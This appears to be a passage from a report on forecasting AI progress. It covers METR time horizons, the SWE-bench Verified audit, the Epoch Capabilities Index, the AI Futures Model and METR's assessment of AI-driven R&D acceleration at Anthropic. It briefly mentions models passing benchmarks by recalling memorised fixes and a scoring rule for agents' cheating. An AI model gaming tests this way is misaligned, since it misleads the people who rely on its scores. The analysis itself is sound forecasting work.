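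METR's three fits are some evidence for acceleration, since the fits that start later give shorter doubling times. But a single jump in 2024 from one steady rate to a faster one would produce the same pattern. AI that helps to build better AI could cause progress to keep accelerating. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic, as measured by test scores, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI's help, though Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

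Cotra gives a different reason in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). Several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the one before. People can divide a month-long project, though, and they nearly always divide one that takes years of work. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it.

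Her colleague Tom proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. For the tasks in METR's old suite, which ran up to about 20 hours, team time and solo time are nearly the same. For longer tasks, solo time may grow much faster than team time, so steady progress in team time would appear as acceleration on METR's chart. Cotra doubts that agents can fully get around the problem by splitting up work, because dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to see the whole might itself be a two-month task.

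The accelerating line in AI 2027 reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter noted that year under tdo's post about GPT-5. GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, and Opus 4.5 later reached 27, more than three doublings short. But the chart that Naam reproduces shows Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the line was only a few months early. Part of that leap may come from the change of task suite and from noise at the top of the scale. Even so, the accelerating curve would have looked much worse in a comparison made in December 2025 than in one made the following spring.

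Forecasts based on steadier trends have instead been too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tests how long a task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). Using data from 2019 to April 2026, the same team had predicted that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within half a year, they estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The test suite was close to saturation by then, and the team gives a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour, but even 8 minutes is above the 7 predicted for 2028.

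*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the shape of these curves can mislead, because no measure of AI capability has a scale on which every step is the same amount of improvement. METR's trend is exponential when plotted in minutes but a straight line when plotted in doublings. This is a good reason not to read a bend in the chart as a change in AI itself. For instance, a jump in horizon from 2 minutes to 30 looks like rapid progress, although tasks hardly get harder for AI over that range. The argument matters much less when forecasting the number METR will publish, which requires only a fixed measuring procedure.

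### The life of SWE-bench Verified

Many forecasts concern the score on a single benchmark, which can't keep doubling because it stops at 100%. Benchmarks also can't distinguish between very weak models. As Epoch AI points out, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%. Scores usually stay between these two limits for only a short time.

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of coding agents in 2025. Each problem is a real bug report from an open-source project, and the agent's fix is checked by running tests. The test is called "Verified" because people had checked every problem. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple harness, while the best public harness with the same model reached 62.2%. By August 2025 the best score was about 75%, according to another comment under tdo's post. In November Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus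 4.5.

Three months later OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

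The faulty problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. An agent could therefore score below 90% despite writing correct code, or reach 90% by remembering fixes from its training data. Someone who had forecast 90% for 2026 would learn little about coding ability from either outcome. A long-range forecast on one benchmark also depends on the test remaining sound and its answers staying out of the training data.

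### Joining benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by putting many of them on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the same kind of S-shaped function as in METR's fit. C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. If ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. On a benchmark with α_b = 8, a model whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 0.2 scores σ(1.6), or 83%.

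An older and a newer model can be placed on the same scale without having taken the same test, as long as each shares some benchmarks with a third model. Ho and colleagues estimated each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. To fix the scale, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. The public ECI uses the same method with different units.

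On the paper's scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The rise is close to a straight line, even though the fit uses no dates. At this rate, a benchmark is useful only briefly. Going from a score of 10% to 90% takes 4.4/α_b units of ability, so the leading models would do it in one year on a benchmark with α_b = 8.

Ho and colleagues then compared ability with METR's horizons and found

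horizon in minutes ≈ exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, a horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, with 2.65, a horizon of about three hours. Both are close to METR's measurements. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every 4.1 months (the paper's main text gives this as "around 5 months").

The correlation is high, with an R² of 0.85. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, and 1 would be perfect. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, reached 0.75 when used alone. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, had a negative R² when used alone, meaning it predicted horizons worse than guessing the average each time, even though the horizon measure is made up mostly of coding tasks.

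The 0.85 deserves a little less trust than it seems to, for two reasons. Ability and task length both rise over time, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate to some extent. Ho and colleagues also chose the models for their check at random, so many were probably no newer than the models they had fitted. Their check therefore tests whether the formula can fill gaps in the existing record, but a forecaster needs to know whether it holds for future models.

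One number also can't describe all of a model's abilities. Claude models did better than their ability score predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain because most models still fail them, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

For the public ECI, Naam gives a rule of thumb that among the models METR tested, about five points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon:

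new h80 = old h80 × 2^(ECI gain/5)

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Under the rule that five points double the horizon, these rates mean a doubling every 4.3 and 3.7 months. Both doubling times are between those of METR's 2023 and 2024 trend lines or very close to them. This is encouraging, although the sources overlap because the five-point rule comes from METR's horizons.

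Forecasters can also use the index to estimate task length where METR has no measurement. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version, the AECI, to estimate that the best available models could finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate assumes that the relationship between index scores and task length also holds for tasks longer than those used to establish it. Naam mainly objects that such estimates are also not a reliable guide to messier work outside the test suite.

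### Forecasting agents' scores in two steps

Pimpale and colleagues tested whether it helps to forecast a general measure of ability first and then work out the benchmark score from that. Their one-step method fits an S-shaped curve directly to the best scores:

score = σ(a × x + b)

The two-step method first fits a straight line that predicts a model's ability, z = c × x + d, where x is either the release date or the logarithm of the computing power used in training. It then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from ability, σ(e × z + f). The line uses only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten (or, when x is based on computing power, no model trained with less of it). The curve uses all the models, which gives it more data.

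They tried two measures of ability, PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena. PC-1 is the single combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Elo has no ceiling, but a rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool.

To test each method on past data, they used six benchmarks and sorted 38 models by date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and predicted the fourth. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points, a kind of average that counts large misses more heavily.

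| Starting from | One step | Two steps, through PC-1 | Two steps, through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Computing power | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

The extra step helped in three of the four cases but did a lot of harm in the fourth, so it doesn't reliably help. The release date predicts surprisingly well, even though it has no direct effect on a model. It probably stands in for better methods and growing computing power, which tend to arrive together. But some test periods lasted only two months, and errors over two months are weak evidence about errors over a year.

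For their forecasts of agents, Pimpale and colleagues went from date to Elo to score. This was the second-best method, but most leading models had an Elo rating, while not all had the benchmark results needed for PC-1. They made separate forecasts for a simple harness and for the best public ones. For January 2026 they predicted:

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best public harness |
|---|---|---|
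| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | – |

A human expert scores 1 on RE-Bench. METR supplied the results and had put little effort into getting the models to perform as well as they could.

The forecast of 87% for SWE-bench Verified was about six points too high if Opus 4.5's 80.9% is the outcome. That error is smaller than the method's typical error in the backtest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned instead that their forecasts might be too low, because they made no allowance for reasoning models that use more computing power while answering. The benchmark's faulty tests may explain part of the shortfall, since they lower the scores of agents that write correct code.

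The other forecasts are much harder to grade. The simple-harness figures apply to an agent with three tools and a limit of 50 messages and two million tokens (pieces of text), so grading them fairly requires running the newer models under the same limits. A company's own Cybench result isn't enough to grade either Cybench forecast, because the company uses its own harness and may allow several attempts per task. For RE-Bench, the survey's result for the end of 2025 was incomplete.

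Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when agents would reach fixed scores. They expected the best harnesses to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) and 90% on Cybench around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029). They also expected agents to match an expert's score on RE-Bench around December 2026, but that interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Because it spans almost eight years, the forecast is hard to prove wrong and too imprecise to help anyone plan.

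### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's forecast of 14 January 2026 shows that the choice of starting year can matter a lot, even for someone who knows the data well. The best model she could use was Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. From 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, and continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She knew the recent trend might be faster but thought the evidence was ambiguous, so she raised her median only to 24 hours.

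METR published its three fits two weeks later. Extended from Opus 4.5 to the end of December 2026, they give about 22, 45 and 124 hours. Cotra's median was just above the lowest of these, and her 80th percentile, about 40 hours, was a little below the middle one. She had adjusted the long-run trend only slightly to account for the faster recent trend, which gives a forecast more than five times as high.

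METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The model had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median forecast now allowed for only one more doubling in ten months. She published a correction in Planned Obsolescence, writing that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months at the recent pace.

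She didn't take the 12 hours literally, and she based her correction on other evidence too. Opus 4.6 had reliably solved four of METR's software tasks of more than eight hours. Outside METR's suite, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and had moved a huge game to another system, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the instructions unusually exact, but the agents had done better than their horizons suggested when taken literally. Her new guess of over 100 hours was for tasks like METR's, which come with less exact instructions than those projects did.

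Astra's work week falls between her two forecasts. If it means 40 hours and remains the year's highest figure, her January median was 0.7 doublings too low and her later forecast of 100 hours was 1.3 doublings too high. At four months per doubling, the first was about three months too slow and the second about five months too fast. The result would also be at the top of her original range of 15 to 40 hours. Her January forecast was thus better than she thought in March, though TH2 contains different tasks from those she had in mind, and a different rule for scoring cheating could change the result by more than either error.

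Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026, with no people needed for the ideas or the work. Other forecasters told her in January that this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought 10% was about right again. She still thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years, because AI seemed worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

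## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

A trend line extends past progress without modelling what caused it. Some forecasters think this leaves out something important, because agents now do part of the work of building their successors. If better agents speed up the research that produces the next ones, progress could accelerate in a way that no line through the old data would show. How much it accelerates depends on what the research needs besides agents.

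### The loop and its brakes

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has an idea for a better training method. She writes code to try it on a small model, runs the experiment and, if the results look good, passes the method to the team preparing the next large model. If an agent cuts the coding from two days to an hour, she can try more ideas each month. The next model should then be better or arrive sooner, and it will help more with the following round. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human intervention.

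Several things slow this feedback loop. Experiments run on chips, and an agent that prepares ten times as many experiments doesn't increase the number of chips available to run them. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Some work is hard to hand over to agents, such as deciding which question deserves a month of computing time or noticing that a good result came from a flaw in the test. A better training method also doesn't improve the agents already in use until the company trains a new model with it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, added this last delay to its forecasting model only in August 2026, and the change made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

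AI can speed up AI research without making software progress accelerate. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency (getting the same ability from half the computing power) takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If each doubling also makes research 1.5 times faster, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same time. If it makes research 1.8 times faster, each doubling takes 83% as long as the last, so if the first takes six months, the second takes five. If it makes research only 1.2 times faster, the second takes seven and a half months and the third more than nine, so software progress slows down even though AI is speeding up the research.

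Companies also keep buying chips and hiring people, which drives progress whether or not the feedback loop from AI speeding up its own development is strong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, expect growth in both training computing power and human labour to slow. AI's help would then have to make up for that slowdown before it could make progress faster than it was before.

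### The bottleneck formula

If agents make a share s of the work go k times faster and leave the rest as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a project that agents don't speed up limits the overall speed-up. If agents make half of a 100-day project 12 times faster, those 50 days shrink to about 4.2. The other 50 days don't change, so the project takes about 54.2 days. The overall speed-up is 100/54.2, or about 1.85.

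| Share of the work that speeds up | Goes 2 times faster | Goes 12 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 7.7 | 20 |

In the top row, even infinitely fast agents could add very little to the 1.85. Extending the same twelvefold speed-up from half of the work to 80% doubles the overall speed-up. Forecasters should therefore care more about which work agents can take over than about how quickly they do the work they already have. In the table, most of the gain arrives when only a small part of the work still depends on people or chips, so acceleration might come late and then quickly.

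The formula can reconcile estimates that seem to conflict. The AI Futures Project says that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated that AI made AI research labour 1.7 times as productive. But thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. With k = 1.7, the formula gives an overall speed-up in that range if labour limits roughly a third to just over half of the work, and computing power or waiting time limits the rest.

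The formula is crude, though. It keeps s fixed, but researchers who could produce code faster would probably change what they do, for instance by analysing each experiment more thoroughly so that they need fewer. This would make the true speed-up larger. The formula also assumes that faster work in one place doesn't create extra work in another, but a team with eight times as much code might have to spend more time reviewing it.

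### The first AI 2027 model and titotal's objections

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and the forecaster Eli Lifland published AI 2027 with several colleagues in April 2025. A separate timelines model, which forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, supported its dates. One of the model's methods was to extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon. In many of its runs, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, which produces the accelerating curve described in the previous section.

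In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique. One of the main objections was that this curve largely determines the forecast in advance, because it reaches infinity after a limited time wherever it starts. The arithmetic supports this. With a first doubling of four months, an agent that starts at one hour reaches 10,000 hours after about 30 months, and one that starts at one minute gets there after about 35. A sixtyfold difference in present ability therefore moves the forecast by less than five months. With steady four-month doublings, the same difference would move it by almost two years. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data badly and had been given little justification.

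In reply, Lifland conceded some of the errors and revised the model, but defended its general shape. He argued that an AI able to do any task a person can do, however long, has no finite horizon, so the curve has to bend upwards at some point before such an AI exists. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moves some way towards titotal's view. It lists disagreement over the accelerating curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizon. Lifland also recalls that in 2025 his own median for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2030, while the model's was December 2028. He had chosen a later date to allow for mistakes he didn't know about, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to right.

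### Inside the AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, came out in December 2025. It forecasts when AI will reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. A method that reaches the same ability with half the chips doubles the effective compute of the existing chips. The model links effective compute to the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that every tenfold increase in training computing power adds the same number of points. In August 2026, the model started from an index of 161, rising by 15 points a year.

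The simulation then runs forward in time, taking projected numbers of chips and human researchers as given. It adds human programmers and agents into total coding labour, and separately tracks research taste, the skill of choosing the most informative experiments. Coding labour, research taste and computing power for experiments together determine how fast software efficiency improves. Better software raises effective compute, which makes the agents more capable, and more capable agents raise coding labour and research taste in the next step.

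The weak point is estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. Nobody has built one, so the forecasters have to infer the amount from something they can measure today. They call this anchoring, and since August they have had three ways to do it.

**Time horizon.** The forecaster picks a horizon at which an agent would qualify as an Automated Coder, fits the relationship between METR's horizons and effective compute, and finds the compute at which the curve reaches the chosen horizon. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years of work to one. METR's first 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 1 hour 3 minutes, which is 10.9 doublings short of a year of 2,000 working hours. At Kokotajlo's four months per doubling, reaching one year would take until autumn 2029, and a three-year requirement would add about six months. His median at the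 time was mid-2028, more than a year earlier, so his forecast depended heavily on horizon growth speeding up. The AI Futures Project admits that it's unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

**Uplift.** Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extend the excess over 1, which they assume grows exponentially:

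months to AC = D × log₂((u_AC − 1)/(u₀ − 1))

Here u₀ is today's uplift, u_AC is the uplift an Automated Coder would give, and D is the doubling time of the excess, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2 for u₀, 20 for u_AC and five months for D. The excess would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and uplift would reach 20 in May 2028. The table shows how far other starting points would move this date.

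| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Months to an uplift of 20 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |

Each starting value in the table has some basis. METR's developer study gave a range of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the responses was 4.

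The doubling time is less certain. Anthropic's surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. But the first figure was the median answer among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the rise could come from who answered and how the company averaged the answers. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who sensed slower growth.

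The amount of code merged is a measure that doesn't rely on people's impressions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of a researcher there. He assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, which is a strong assumption for code written by agents. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

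Annualised revenue at the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capabilities index. The forecasters extend that relationship to guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. If that is ten times today's revenue, the company would get there in 12 months if its revenue grew tenfold a year, or in 17 months if it grew fivefold. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and their median is five to seven times a year.

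Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* why this anchor could mislead. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81x in the first three months of 2026, but some of its growth came from taking market share. It can't keep doing that once it has most of the market, and its growth may then fall towards OpenAI's slower rate. A forecaster who treated the earlier growth as a sign of AI capability would have counted customers switching suppliers as AI progress.

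The three anchors gave quite similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking, but they are not independent. All three feed the same simulation, and the same few people chose the numbers for each. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen what the simple uplift formula gave before he set his own values for it. The agreement between the anchors does make an arithmetic error in one of them less likely.

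In August the authors also made their dates conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible. A late arrival would not count against the forecast if companies or governments had deliberately slowed development, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged in September. This condition is legitimate, but it will be hard to judge afterwards how much of a delay was deliberate.

In February 2026 Kwa published a much simpler model for METR, with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Model's 33. It treats the work that agents can't yet do as the bottleneck, so if agents have taken over a share f of the work, human labour counts for 1/(1 − f) times as much. The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the model leaves out both full automation and superhuman research taste. Its median forecast for automating more than 99% of AI research and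 development was late 2032. Kwa deliberately chose cautious assumptions, so the result is useful mainly as a check that very large effects don't require the more dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model. Having fewer parameters also makes it easier to see which assumption produced the date.

### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved

The milestones in this record changed along with the dates, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

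| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | about 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | slightly earlier | slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

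In 2025, the forecasts moved to later dates mostly because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could automate coding completely.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April 2026 the forecasters had switched to Time Horizon 1.1, added new models including Opus 4.6, and shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also relaxed his requirement for an Automated Coder because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Outside the benchmarks, Claude Code had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. The forecasters gave a little weight to AI company researchers who kept predicting automated research even sooner than they did, but noted that many other researchers expected it later.

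The new anchors introduced in August made little difference. Kokotajlo set his date one month earlier than the model's to account for how AI 2027 was holding up. Brendan Halstead, giving his forecasts for the first time, lowered the 70% chance the model gave him of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it too confident.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts because of a single METR study, which they took to show that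 AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They wrote the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

Kokotajlo's median moved by well over a year between December and April, and by another large amount in November. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but with revisions this large, anyone planning around these dates should pay more attention to the width of the forecasts than to the medians.

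### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis.

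The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on evidence it couldn't publish, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

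METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it, and says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The AI Futures Project gets its factor of 1.7 by taking 80% of the measured extra 0.9, which is 0.72, and adding 1. The factor is uncertain because the 80% is a guess and the 0.9 is an uncertain measurement.

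The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on the company's Slack chat, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

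Under the bottleneck formula, a twelvefold gain for staff is consistent with a twofold gain for the company if staff labour limits about 55% of the work. A true staff gain of fourfold would also give the company a twofold gain if labour limited two-thirds of the work, as would a threefold gain if it limited three-quarters. The company's overall pace is therefore not enough to work out how much its employees exaggerate.

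METR found no serious bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. Interviewees said that AI mostly helped people with their research and seldom made fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

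Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed but couldn't overrule the decision. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement more than METR itself says is ideal.

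There is some reason to trust METR over Anthropic's public account. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version was more tentative. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

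### Is the doubling real, and is AI the cause?

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how the scores are analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain.

Anthropic may have made a one-time jump. Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models, and a larger model can raise the average growth over a year without changing the pace afterwards. thezvi grants that someone looking only at public models could explain the growth this way, but thinks the unreleased ones rule it out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. If so, the acceleration was real but smaller, and some of the 1.9 came from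 a step that the company can't repeat every year.

Another explanation is catching up, since a company that starts behind its rivals can improve faster than they do for a while by adopting methods they have already shown to work. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. It also accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later pace seem fast by comparison. If 1.4 were right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.3, and the November forecasts would lose much of their support.

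Even if the company's training computing power didn't grow faster after October 2025, its number of researchers, chips for experiments or spending on training data might have. That would have sped up its progress without any help from AI. METR could account for some of this because it had access to headcount and much of the computing data, but readers can't see how it did so. New training methods can also speed up progress without AI contributing to its own development, as Epoch AI found for the first reasoning models.

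The AECI mostly covers tasks that a computer can check, so progress on it may overstate progress on research that calls for judgement. Naam argues from companies' internal task data that AI performance on real work is improving much more slowly than benchmark scores. METR notes, however, that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that automating more research tasks could speed up progress again.

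The evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic seems fairly strong to METR's team, most of whom accepted it despite having reasons to expect diminishing returns. The evidence that the feedback loop is strong enough to keep accelerating progress is much weaker. A one-time doubling of the pace would show that AI had helped, but a runaway loop would require the pace to keep rising. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the doubling. If growth stays near 29 over the next year, the loop is roughly offsetting the factors that slow progress. Growth of 40 or 50 points without a matching rise in chips and staff would be much better evidence for the forecasts of 2027.

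## Asking forecasters, and how their answers turned out

The dates from the AI Futures Model depend on the judgement of a few people who work closely together. Another method is to ask hundreds of people the same questions and combine their answers, in the hope that individual errors cancel out. But if everyone starts from the same outdated figure, most of them will err in the same direction, and asking more people won't help.

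### Who answers, and how organisers combine the answers

The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a forecasting survey for 2025 that anyone could take. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland promoted it on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Some well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have brought in followers who share their views.

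The Forecasting Research Institute chooses the respondents for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). In many rounds it also questions members of the public for comparison. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from the panel.

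In a prediction market, people bet by trading shares, and if a share that pays 1 when an event happens costs 0.18, the market's probability is 18%. In Manifold's play-money market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, one trader offered to bet at 7% on a doubling time below three months, and another staked 12,000 units of the site's currency against it. By March 2026 the market's probability was 18%. On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities instead of trading. They can revise them at any time, and the site gives recent answers more weight.

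Forecasts on markets and platforms can change within hours of a new model's release, while survey answers are fixed on the day the survey closes. But a survey can also collect written reasons, so researchers can work out afterwards why people were wrong.

AI Digest combines forecasts by taking the median of each forecaster's median, so one extreme answer has little effect. If five people forecast revenue of $10, $14, $16, $20 and $60 billion, the median is $16 billion, while the average is $24 billion. The combined figure doesn't show how much the five disagree.

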